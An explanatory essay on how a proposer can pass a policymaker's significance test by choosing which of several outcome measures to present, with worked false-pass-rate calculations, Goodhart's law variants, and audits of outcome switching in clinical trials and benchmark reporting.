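# Passing a policymaker's test by choosing which measure to present

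## What the policymaker checks and what the proposer can choose

Governments, regulators, funders and journal editors often have to approve or refuse proposals whose quality they cannot see. They rely on something they can measure, such as patients' survival, pupils' scores or the earnings of people who took a course. Usually several such measures bear on the same proposal, and the proposer often chooses which to present and can pick the one with the best result. Even if every number it presents is true, a good result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a proposal with no quality at all would have had several chances to look good by luck. Statisticians call this cherry-picking or p-hacking, and economists model it as a game between someone who holds evidence and someone who must decide.

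Suppose a ministry must decide whether to renew a job-training programme, and the provider wants it renewed. The provider has followed its trainees and a similar group who did not take the course. It can compare the two groups on ten outcomes: employment after six months, employment after a year, monthly earnings, hours worked, weeks until the first job, time spent in that job, benefit claims, vocational certificates, employers' ratings, and people's own ratings of their prospects. The provider may present any one of the ten.

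The ministry is the policymaker and the provider is the proposer. The ministry cares about how much the course improves people's working lives. This is the course's merit, written θ, which is zero for a course that does nothing. Nobody observes θ directly, but each of the ten outcomes is a measure, an observable indicator of merit.

### One measure and one threshold

Suppose first that the provider must present monthly earnings, and that its trainees earn £40 a month more than the comparison group. Some of that difference could be luck, since a few trainees might have found good jobs anyway. The usual measure of such luck is the standard error, which is the typical amount by which the result would vary if the provider repeated the study with new people. If the standard error is £20, the result is two standard errors above zero.

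A hypothesis test calculates how often a result this good would occur if the course had no merit (the null hypothesis). When errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, a course with no merit has a 5% chance of a result more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. So a ministry that tests at the 5% level sets its threshold at 1.645 standard errors, here £32.90, and renews the programme if the result is higher. The test is one-sided because only a high result counts in the programme's favour. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, use the same test in the worked example that opens their theory of selective reporting. Many authors state the rule in p-values instead. The p-value is the probability that a course with no merit would do at least as well as this one, here about 2.3%. Requiring a p-value below 5% is equivalent to requiring a result more than 1.645 standard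 errors above zero.

Two probabilities describe how well the check works. The false pass rate is the probability that the ministry renews a course without merit, which the threshold of 1.645 fixes at 5% as long as there is only one measure. Power is the probability that it renews a course with a given amount of merit. A course whose true effect is two standard errors passes 64% of the time, and one with a true effect of three standard errors passes 91% of the time. Raising the threshold to 2.326 lowers the false pass rate to 1%, but the course with an effect of two standard errors then passes only 37% of the time. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of p-values, where stricter thresholds reduce both false positives and true discoveries.

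Even when no one selects which measure to present, worthless courses can make up much more than 5% of those that pass, because the 5% is the share of worthless courses that pass. If 80 of 100 courses are worthless and the other 20 have an effect of two standard errors, about four worthless courses and thirteen good ones pass, so nearly a quarter of the renewals are mistakes.

### Ten measures of the same merit

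Now give the provider its choice back. Express each measure in its own standard errors, and write the result on measure i as

Xᵢ = θ + bᵢ + εᵢ

The term bᵢ is the lasting gap, the part of the measure that departs from merit and stays there in every fresh sample. Employers' ratings might have a large one if the provider places most trainees with firms it has dealt with for years, whose managers rate generously and will do so again next year. The term εᵢ is the sampling error, the luck that a new group of trainees would redraw. (The difference matters a great deal once the ministry can test a second time.)

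The ten sampling errors are not separate pieces of luck. Earnings, hours and benefit claims all come from the same people, so an unusually employable intake improves all of them at once. The correlation ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, describes how closely the errors of two measures move together. One simple way to build this in is to split each error into a shared part and a part of its own:

εᵢ = √ρ · c + √(1−ρ) · uᵢ

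Here c is the luck that all ten measures share and uᵢ is the luck specific to measure i, each with a standard deviation of one. If the lasting gaps are zero, the provider's best measure is the one with the highest uᵢ. The choice of measure doesn't affect c. When ρ is 1, the ten results are identical and choosing among them doesn't help the provider, but when ρ is 0 the provider can choose from ten independent draws.

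The published models are mostly simpler than this. Kasy and Spiess's example has two independent results that both centre on θ, such as estimates from two experimental sites. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), a researcher can show the highest of k independent draws, each equal to θ plus noise. Neither model includes lasting gaps. The equation above also simplifies by assuming that all ten measures respond equally strongly to merit, which certificates and earnings probably do not.

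### Who moves when, and what counts as selection

The ministry first announces that the provider must present one measure and that the programme will continue if the result exceeds the threshold. The provider then sees all ten results and presents one, and the ministry renews the programme or refuses. Because the rule comes first, the provider knows the threshold when it chooses a measure, and the ministry can choose the rule with the provider's response in mind. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses the same order, with a regulator that picks a p-value threshold and a company that then decides whether to take part, based on its private beliefs about its product. Kasy and Spiess add a step before the data arrive, in which the proposer can commit to an analysis (pre-registration).

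The provider may withhold results, but it may not invent or alter them. Kasy and Spiess impose the same restriction and note that withholding works only with plausible deniability. If the ministry knew that ten results existed and had seen only one, it could ask for the other nine. In practice it often does not know, because the provider may never have run the one-year survey, or too few employers may have replied. In their two-site example, the first result exists with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, and only the proposer knows which it has.

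*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) distinguishes three other ways to get a flattering result without faking one. A researcher can run the trial where it is likely to succeed, steer the most promising subjects into the treated group, or run several experiments and report only the favourable ones. The job-training provider could test in a town that is short of workers, enrol the most employable applicants, or leave the bad years out of its report. The paper does not cover the choice among outcome variables, which is the provider's choice here. That choice is closest to selective reporting, because the provider makes it after seeing the results.

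Much of the research on gaming concerns a different behavior, spending effort to inflate one fixed measure. Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, model borrowers who know which figure a lender will score them on and raise it at a cost. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, likewise assume that people alter the inputs to a prediction model at a cost. The provider would be doing this if it found its trainees a week of temporary work just before the six-month count.

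Inflation is limited by its cost, since each extra point takes more money. The gain from selection, which is free once the results are in, depends on the number of measures and how much chance affects each one independently of the others. Gamba and Hennesy find that when every borrower inflates by the same amount, the lender can lower all the scores by that amount and predict as well as if nobody had inflated. The ministry could try a similar correction for selection, but the right size depends on how many results the provider looked through, which the ministry may not know. An audit would not help much either, because an auditor who recalculated the presented figure from the raw data would find it correct.

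### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and the name comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use growth in the money supply as an intermediate target for controlling inflation. There are several definitions of money, and each country tended to pick the one whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. A Bank of England paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, reported that total holdings of broadly defined money had grown persistently faster than the equations predicted, and attributed this to changes in banks' behaviour after a reform of credit control in 1971.

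Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997.

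Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets. The standard explanation is that people and banks changed their behaviour, but some of the pattern would appear even if nobody reacted. Like a provider that picks the best of ten outcomes, a central bank that picks the best-fitting of several aggregates is picking partly on luck, which does not carry over into the following years.

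Goodhart's law in its original sense fits inflation better than selection. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine regularities that hold only under particular institutions. Sales of wedding rings may predict births, but a government that restricts ring sales will not get fewer babies, because couples will marry without rings. When a provider selects a measure, no such regularity has to break down. Monthly earnings and the other nine measures each reflect merit exactly as well after the ministry announces its rule as they did before, but the link between merit and whichever measure the provider presents weakens.

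Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures into four variants by mechanism:

- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects high values of the measure selects high noise too.
- **Extremal:** the relationship held over the ordinary range and fails at extreme values. A placement rate near 100% might occur only in towns where anybody can find work.
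- **Causal:** the policymaker's own intervention breaks the link, as when a ministry pays firms to hire trainees and then reads the hiring figures as evidence about the training.
- **Adversarial:** another party with different goals causes the failure.

The provider's choice among ten measures combines the regressional and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law. The regressional effect occurs even with a single honest measure. Suppose that merit varies across programmes around an average of zero, with the same spread as the sampling error. A programme that scores 2 then has an expected merit of only 1, and on average the other half of its score is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, and that an adversary can make it worse, as the provider does by searching ten results for the luckiest. If a score of 2 is the best of ten, the expected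 merit is below 1. The closest case they describe, which they call Campbell's law, differs slightly because the regulator's metric is fixed and the agent selects on a second metric of its own, whereas here the provider chooses which metric the ministry will use.

The ministry's check is weaker than it looks, but it still favours better programmes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a way to test this, which is to keep raising the pass mark and track the average value of the goal among the cases that pass. In the strong form of the law, that average falls towards its minimum. With normally distributed errors and no lasting gaps, it keeps rising, even when every provider presents the best of its ten results.

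### Taking the result at face value

The harm from selection also depends on whether the ministry expects it. A ministry that doesn't expect it treats the figure it receives as the only one and leaves the threshold at 1.645. Kasy and Spiess call this the naive test. Their proposer has two results and can report the first, the second or the two pooled, whichever passes, so the test no longer limits the false pass rate to 5%.

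A ministry can allow for selection by refusing any proposer that does not report everything. This keeps the false pass rate within 5%, but in the two-site example both results exist only 45% of the time, so even an excellent proposal fails more often than not. A milder rule is to accept a single result but require a higher one. Di Tillio and colleagues' *Strategic Sample Selection* finds that, under this milder rule, the best of several draws is more informative than one random draw if the noise is normal and the policymaker knows how many draws the researcher had. The policymaker then turns away fewer good proposals at the same false pass rate.

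Even a policymaker who takes the result at face value does not always lose overall. In an example from the same paper, the noise is symmetric and the policymaker is undecided beforehand. When the researcher shows the better of two draws instead of a single draw, the loss from extra false passes exactly equals the gain from accepting more good proposals. This balance does not help a ministry whose aim is to hold false passes to 5%. Uncertainty about the number of draws tends to hurt even a policymaker who expects selection.

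Real evaluators do not seem to match the theory closely. In a laboratory experiment on selective sampling, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants played the roles of researcher and evaluator. The researchers selected much as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, even though they mostly responded to changed conditions in the predicted direction. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

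## Working out how often a proposal without merit passes

Suppose the course has no merit and none of its measures has a lasting gap, so every result the provider holds is due to luck. The ministry set its threshold at 1.645 standard errors because it expected to see one result, but the provider presents the best of K. The course fails only if all K results fall short of the threshold, so the false pass rate is one minus the probability that they all do.

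### Independent measures

A single result falls short with probability 1 − α, where α is the rate at which the ministry means to let worthless courses through, here 5%. If the K sampling errors are independent (ρ = 0), the probability that all of them fall short is 1 − α multiplied by itself K times. This gives

False pass rate = 1 − (1 − α)^K

A provider with five measures gets a worthless course through 23% of the time. With ten measures the rate is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%. *Guidelines for Multiple Testing in Impact Evaluations* (2008), written for evaluators of school programmes by IES, the US education department's research institute, gives the same figures for five and twenty tests, and 92% for fifty. The World Bank's *Tools of the Trade* mentions, as an extreme case, an evaluation of a development programme with 334 outcome variables. If 334 results were independent, the chance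 that a worthless programme had no favourable result would be below one in ten million.

The provider could work down its list and stop at the first result that passes, rather than look at every result before choosing. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) point out in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* that the false pass rate is the same either way, because both methods succeed whenever at least one result clears the threshold.

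They also work out a case that matches the naive test in Kasy and Spiess's two-site example. When both results exist and the proposer can report either one or the two pooled, the false pass rate is 11%. Without the pooled option, two independent results would give 9.75%. Pooling adds little because a pooled result mostly passes when one of its parts does. In the example, both results exist only 45% of the time and exactly one exists 50% of the time, so the naive test's average false pass rate is about 7.5%.

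The ministry is deciding whether to renew a course, and it makes a mistake whenever a worthless course passes on any measure, so it needs the error rate for the whole procedure. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that selection raises the error rate under one school of statistical inference and not under another. In its example, the actual rate is 0.098 against a nominal 0.05, which is the figure for two independent tests. The argument has some force for a reader who only wants to know whether earnings rose, because a test of earnings is wrong 5% of the time when they did not, however many other tests the provider ran.

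### Correlated measures

The provider's ten results come from the same trainees, so their errors are correlated. The split from the previous section, εᵢ = √ρ · c + √(1−ρ) · uᵢ, makes this case manageable. *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (Das and Bhandari, 2019) uses the same split to study the chance of at least one false rejection among many tests.

First hold the shared luck c fixed. Measure i clears a threshold of z standard errors if its own luck uᵢ is greater than (z − √ρ · c) / √(1−ρ). Once c is fixed, the ten values of uᵢ are independent, so the probability that all of them fall short is again a single probability raised to the power K. Then average over the values that c could have taken:

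False pass rate = 1 − E[ Φ( (z − √ρ · c) / √(1−ρ) )^K ]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and E is the average over c. When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the one for independent measures, and as ρ approaches 1, its value approaches α.

With ten measures, ρ = 0.5 and an average intake of trainees (c = 0), each measure passes only if its own luck is at least 2.33 standard deviations above average. That happens 1% of the time, so the best of the ten passes 9.6% of the time. If the intake is one standard deviation better than average, the threshold falls to 1.33, and the best of the ten passes 62% of the time. The rate rises to 99% if the intake is two standard deviations better than average, and falls to 0.4% if it is one standard deviation worse. Averaged over all possible intakes, the false pass rate is 25%. At ρ = 0.9, this average is 11.5%.

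False pass rates at a 5% threshold, rounded to whole percentages:

| Measures to choose from (K) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 34% | 14% |

Correlation between the measures' errors protects the ministry by concentrating the passing measures in fewer worthless courses. A provider needs only one passing measure, so extra ones for the same course don't help it. Each of a worthless course's ten measures has a 5% chance of clearing the threshold, so the average is half a passing measure per course, whatever the correlation. When errors are independent, 40% of worthless courses have at least one passing measure, and those courses have 1.2 each on average. At ρ = 0.5, 25% of worthless courses have at least one, with an average of two each. At ρ = 0.9, the share falls to 11.5%, with an average of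 more than four each.

Correlation between the measures gives only limited protection. Even when every pair of measures has a correlation of 0.9, choosing among ten of them more than doubles the false pass rate. When there are few measures, most of the benefit comes only at very high correlations. With two measures, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the rate by one percentage point, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by almost four. Das and Bhandari (2020), in *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal*, found the same shape in simulations with stricter thresholds. For a small number of tests, the error rate is a concave function of the correlation, so it falls slowly at first and then faster. For very large numbers of tests, the function is convex, so the rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

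ρ depends on what the proposer is free to choose. Elliott and colleagues compare several choices that economists can make when they analyse data. Choosing among separate datasets gives independent draws, whereas changing only how the standard error is calculated in a long time series gives nearly identical results, so the false pass rate hardly rises. They relate this to the psychologist Uri Simonsohn's distinction between "fast" p-hacking, in which results change a lot from one analysis to the next, and "slow" p-hacking, in which they barely change. A choice among outcomes, like the provider's, lies between these extremes, and its exact position has to be estimated from data. Two measures of earnings might have a ρ close to 0.9, while earnings and employers' ratings could have a much lower one.

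IES ran simulations for ten outcomes and got 40% at ρ = 0, 24% at 0.6 and 18% at 0.8. Its tests were two-tailed, so a significantly bad result also counted as a finding. For the ministry's one-sided test, the formula gives about 15% at ρ = 0.8.

### The threshold and the noise

Better data leaves less luck to select from, but whether that reduces the problem depends on how the policymaker states the threshold.

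Suppose first that the threshold is a fixed amount in the measure's own units. The ministry might require a gain of at least one unit, worth £50 a month, and let the provider show the best of ten independent results from ten towns. If the sampling error of each result has standard deviation σ, in the same units, the chance that a worthless course passes is 1 − Φ(1/σ)^10.

| Standard deviation of the error (σ) | One fixed measure | Best of ten |
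|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

Reducing noise greatly lowers the false pass rate, but halving σ takes about four times as many trainees, so going from the top row to the bottom takes sixteen times as many. Selection still multiplies the false pass rate in every row, by about five in the first and by almost exactly ten in the last. The multiplier is larger when passes are rare because two measures then hardly ever pass together, so each additional measure adds almost its full chance of passing. Even after selection, the false pass rate in the last row is close to zero.

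Now suppose the ministry sets its threshold in standard errors, as in the usual significance test. With a standard error of £20, the provider needs to show a gain of £32.90. If it enrols sixteen times as many trainees, the standard error falls to £5 and the provider needs only £8.22. Because the threshold shrinks in proportion to the noise, a worthless course with ten independent measures passes 40% of the time in both cases. A larger study improves power and limits how large a lucky result can be, but it doesn't lower the false pass rate. Asking for larger samples therefore helps with selection only if the ministry also requires a minimum gain in pounds.

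A stricter threshold does lower the false pass rate, at the cost in power described earlier. At the 1% level (2.326 standard errors), the best of ten independent measures passes 9.6% of the time, and the best of ten at ρ = 0.5 passes 6.7% of the time. Correlation removes less than a third of the false passes at that threshold, compared with almost two-fifths at the 5% level. Very extreme results on two measures seldom coincide, even when the measures are fairly closely related. (How far the threshold has to move to restore a 5% rate is a later subject.)

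### How much the best result overstates merit

The shared luck c averages zero whichever measure the provider presents, so the expected gain from choosing comes entirely from the separate part. For ten measures the highest of the ten values of uᵢ averages 1.54, and the expected boost is therefore

1.54 × σ × √(1−ρ)

With a standard error of £20, the best of ten independent results overstates the effect by about £31 a month on average. A worthless course with ten independent measures will therefore typically show a gain just short of the ministry's £32.90 threshold. Correlation between the measures reduces the overstatement to about £22 at ρ = 0.5, but it is still almost £10 at ρ = 0.9.

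The multiplier rises slowly with the number of measures. It is 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about two for thirty. The first few alternatives produce most of the boost, so cutting a provider's list from thirty measures to ten would remove only about a quarter of it.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where it arises without any dishonesty. A decision maker makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options, picks the option with the highest estimate, and on average finds it worse than estimated. The ministry would be disappointed in the same way if it looked through the ten outcomes itself and judged the course by the best one.

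Choosing which measure to present also boosts the apparent effect of a proposal with real merit. Elliott and colleagues show that, with two candidate results, always reporting the better one overstates the effect by the same amount whatever the true effect is. Stopping at the first result that passes overstates it less when the true effect is large, because a good proposal often passes at the first attempt.

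If some measures always make the course look better than it is, the provider will tend to present one of those, and less of its advantage will come from luck. Smith and Winkler also model options that differ in true value. Their first calculations suggested that the disappointment shrinks quickly as the options move apart, but their 2007 correction reported an error in the simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and at a spacing of two it is still 0.21. So luck still matters when the measures differ a good deal. The decline is also little reassurance to the ministry, because a provider that relies less on luck may be relying more on a gap that will reappear in every new sample.

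### What a pass is worth as evidence

A ministry wants to know how likely a course that has passed is to have merit. That depends on what share of proposals have merit, and on how often proposals with and without merit pass.

Suppose that 10% of proposals have merit, and that each of these has an 80% chance of passing on a single fixed measure. Evaluators commonly plan their samples for 80% power, which here corresponds to a true effect of about 2.5 standard errors. Of 1,000 proposals, 100 have merit and 900 do not. When the ministry fixes the measure, 80 proposals with merit and 45 without it pass, so 64% of those that pass have merit.

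If every provider chooses the best of ten measures with ρ = 0.5, 99 of the 100 good proposals pass, because selection helps them too, but so do about 222 of the worthless ones. Only 31% of the proposals that pass are good. If the ten measures are independent, nearly all the good proposals pass along with 361 worthless ones, and the share of passing proposals that are good falls to 22%. At ρ = 0.9, that share is about 47%.

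Selection therefore has a benefit to weigh against the false passes. Compared with using a single fixed measure, choosing among ten at ρ = 0.5 passes 19 more good proposals that would have failed through bad luck. It also passes 177 more worthless ones, about nine for each additional good one. A ministry might accept that if the courses cost little and missing a good one did great harm, but most regulators of medicines would not.

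Before the test, the odds that a proposal has merit are 1 to 9. A pass on one fixed measure multiplies those odds by 16, the 80% pass rate of good proposals divided by the 5% pass rate of worthless ones. A pass on the best of ten measures multiplies them by only 4 if ρ = 0.5, and by 2.5 if the measures are independent. These multipliers don't depend on how common merit is, but the share of deserved passes does, and selection does the most harm where good proposals are rare. If half of all proposals had merit, 94% of passes would be deserved under a fixed measure and 80% under the best of ten at ρ = 0.5.

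A ministry that ignores selection will use the multiplier of 16 anyway. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) includes this mistake in a model of how scientific claims come to be accepted. In the model, the actual false positive rate determines how often a false claim produces a positive result, but readers update their beliefs using the nominal rate printed in the paper. One example sets the nominal rate at 5% and the actual rate at 25%, which is also the rate for the best of ten measures at ρ = 0.5. The inflated rate makes it much more likely that a false claim is accepted as fact. The ministry would similarly believe that about two-thirds of the courses it renews are good when fewer than a third are.

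### Which assumptions drive the figures

The formula for independent measures does not require normal errors. If each measure has exactly a 5% chance of passing by luck, the best of ten has a 40% chance whatever the shape of the distribution. The other results do depend on normality, especially when the threshold is far above the mean. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, with the same mean of zero and standard deviation of 0.25. With the threshold fixed at one unit, the best of ten independent measures then passes 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.03% under the normal distribution. Averages over several hundred trainees are usually close to normal, but an average over twelve employers who returned a questionnaire may not be.

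The shape of the errors also affects how much a policymaker can recover by expecting selection. Di Tillio and colleagues found that the best of several draws is more informative than a single random draw, but this result depends on normal noise. With exponential noise, the single random draw is more informative.

The formulas assume for convenience that every pair of measures is equally correlated, but real measures tend to come in groups. Suppose five of the provider's outcomes come from payroll records and five from a questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between the groups. The false pass rate is then 18%, but putting the average correlation over all pairs, 0.4, into the formula would give 28%. The provider has the equivalent of nearly four independent chances to pass, about two from each group, whereas using the average correlation would give more than six.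 Anyone applying these formulas should therefore look at the pattern of correlations before averaging them.

Errors can also move in opposite directions. Trainees who spend the winter studying for certificates have less time for paid work, so an intake with unusually many certificates might have unusually low earnings. Negative correlation can push the false pass rate above the figure for independent errors. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) includes a short proof that, however the results are correlated, the chance that the best of them exceeds a threshold is at most the sum of each result's chance of doing so. For ten measures at the 5% level, the false pass rate is therefore at most 50%.

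The calculations also assume that the provider has all ten results and may present any of them. If each result exists only half the time, independently of the others, the false pass rate with independent errors falls from 40% to 22%, about the same as for five measures that always exist. If the provider had to name its measure before seeing the data, the rate would be 5%. A provider that must pay for each measure might stop before it has all ten results, so the 40% figure also assumes that measuring costs the provider nothing.

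The false pass rates here may be too low because they leave out lasting gaps between a measure and true merit. If employers' ratings overstate a worthless course's merit by one standard error, the course passes on that measure alone 26% of the time. Collecting four times as many ratings halves the standard error but leaves the gap unchanged, so the gap now equals two standard errors and the course passes 64% of the time.

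## Telling whether a measure was picked for its result

A favourable figure looks the same whether the provider named the measure in advance or found it by searching through ten. To tell the difference, the ministry needs to compare the figure with something else, such as an earlier statement of what the provider meant to measure, the results it left out, or the results that other providers present under the same rule. All of these checks raise false alarms, some of them often.

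### Comparing the measure with an earlier record

Medicine has the best records for telling whether a measure was picked for its result. Before recruiting patients for a clinical trial, researchers normally enter its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, in a public registry. Anyone can later compare the registry entry with the published paper. If the primary outcomes differ, researchers call it outcome switching.

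In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They looked for a protocol or registry entry dated before each trial began, then searched the published paper for every outcome listed in that document. This took one to seven hours per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy between the planned and reported outcomes.

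Most of the discrepancies were in secondary outcomes, so the 87% figure doesn't show how many trials switched their main measure. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 registered primary outcomes, and 13 trials left out at least one. Only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes appeared in the papers, which also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new. Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it, but few papers did. They also summarise a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits, which is a better guide to how often trials switch their main measure. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

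Researchers can edit their registry entries, so a switch can be hidden if someone updates the entry and then publishes a paper that matches it. For *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023), Holst, Haslberger and colleagues read the full edit histories of 292 trials at German university hospitals. A primary outcome changed in 55% of the trials, and in 23% the change was major, meaning that researchers added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. In 14% of the trials, the latest entry agreed with the paper and only the history revealed the change. Papers mentioned the change for only two of the 161 trials that had one. A ministry that keeps a register should therefore compare the provider's figure with the register entry as it stood before the data came in.

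Many changes are innocent. Some of the changes Holst and colleagues counted only added detail, such as who records a patient's seizures. Their reviewers agreed only moderately about which papers differed from the registry, partly because some papers don't specify which outcome is primary. An editor may be responsible for an omission, since the *New England Journal of Medicine* told Goldacre's team that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found 19 trials with changed registry entries, and the publications justified eight of the changes.

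A change that looks minor can decide the result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of its bleeding outcome, in which the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Auditors disagree on how to class such changes. Holst and colleagues treat a change in when the outcome is assessed as minor, whereas *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, an audit of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, treats it as major. This was the most common discrepancy in that audit, found in 32 of the 76 trials that had any discrepancy.

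The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, because researchers who switch outcomes for unrelated reasons have no motive to favour significant results. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 audit in which 19 of 23 assessable discrepancies favoured significance, and another in which 54 of 82 did. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, only 6 of 16 did. It is hard to say what share of innocent changes would favour significance. These figures may also understate the problem, because auditors can classify a switch only if they can find the result for the original outcome, so they can't count cases where a researcher hid it completely.

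### Positive trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared trials from before and after registration became standard. Such a comparison can suggest how many positive results depend on the freedom to choose a measure, which audits of individual papers don't show. The 55 large trials they compared tested drugs and supplements for heart disease and were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 25 later trials were all registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

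Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have presented a positive result, almost the same share as before 2000. The range depends on whether the twelve include the two trials that succeeded on their actual primary outcome.

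This is roughly what selection would produce, but other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more directly involved in running its trials. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with stronger alternatives. They do not claim that registration caused the fall.

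Their figures on deaths also suggest that selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%. Researchers have little freedom to redefine death, so choosing among outcomes should affect it less. Yet 5 of the 24 early trials that reported deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later ones. The numbers are too small to exclude chance (p = 0.29), but if the decline is real, something other than selection contributed to it.

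Trials from a single period show a much smaller difference. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found positive results in 67% of 222 trials registered in advance and 73% of 848 others, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.105). Researchers decided for themselves whether to register, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Registration also does little to stop selection if researchers switch outcomes after registering and nobody checks.

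### Changing what the result is compared with

A proposer can also keep the measure and change the comparison. For example, a mutual fund's prospectus compares the fund's return with that of a market index, called its benchmark. Suppose a fund returned 6% last year while its benchmark returned 8%. If the managers switch to an index that returned 5%, the new prospectus can use only accurate numbers and still show the fund one point ahead of its benchmark instead of two points behind.

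A fund may switch to a weaker index to make its past returns look better. An investor can catch this by finding the earlier prospectus and calculating those returns against both indices. The switch may be innocent if the fund has moved, for instance, from buying large companies to buying small ones, and the new index suits it better. The old index is then still the right comparison for the years before the change. Across many funds, innocent switches should replace a strong index with a weak one about as often as the reverse.

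Researchers who develop AI models choose their comparisons too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning, a form of training. The papers' scores for the models before this training were well below those already published for the same models, and the improvements disappeared when measured against the published scores. The low scores need not have been deliberate, since a model's score depends on the prompt and settings, and a research team may be better at running its own method than the one it wants to beat.

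### Asking for the other results

If there is no earlier record, the ministry can ask the provider for its results on the other nine outcomes. A refusal is suspicious, but the provider may not have them. The request is more useful if the ministry can show that the data exist, for instance because trainees remember filling in a questionnaire. Gaps are more worrying if they depend on what the results were. Prieto and colleagues report estimates that the odds of full reporting are 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant outcomes as for others.

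It also helps to ask for results in a form that doesn't allow selective reporting. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Each score could be accurate even if no single model achieved them all. A table with every model's score on every benchmark would have shown that the team had switched models.

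An investigator who has many proposals to compare can test whether a measure is left out more often when it would look bad. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tried this on 1,122 cases in which papers had compared an AI method with an alternative. Papers were about equally likely to report computing costs whether or not the AI method performed better (p = 0.81). This is mild evidence against selective reporting, but the test related missing costs to performance, not to the costs themselves. If authors left out costs because they were high, the test would detect this only if methods with high computing costs also tended to perform differently from those with low ones.

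### Comparing the presented result with the rest

Suppose the provider hands over all ten results. In the ten-measure model, the luck specific to the best measure averages 1.54 × σ × √(1−ρ). The ten separate pieces of luck average zero, so the other nine must average about a ninth of that amount below zero. Selection alone therefore puts the presented result, on average,

1.7 × σ × √(1−ρ)

above the mean of the other nine. With a standard error of £20 a month, that is £34 if the errors are independent, £24 at ρ = 0.5 and £11 at ρ = 0.9. Merit and shared luck affect all ten results equally and cancel out, so the expected gap is the same for a good course as for a worthless one.

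A measure that the provider fixed in advance should, on average, match the others. It would exceed their mean by this much only about 5% of the time, whereas the best of ten measures would do so a little under half the time. A gap this large therefore looks like useful evidence that the provider picked the measure for its result.

The check is much less useful if the ministry runs it only on courses that have passed. A worthless course that passes on one fixed measure does so by luck, and with independent errors its result on that measure is on average 2.1 standard errors above the other nine. For a worthless course that passes on the best of ten, the average gap is about 2.2, so the gap hardly distinguishes a provider that searched from one that got lucky. It works better for strong courses that would have passed on almost any measure, because an honest choice then leaves an average gap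 near zero.

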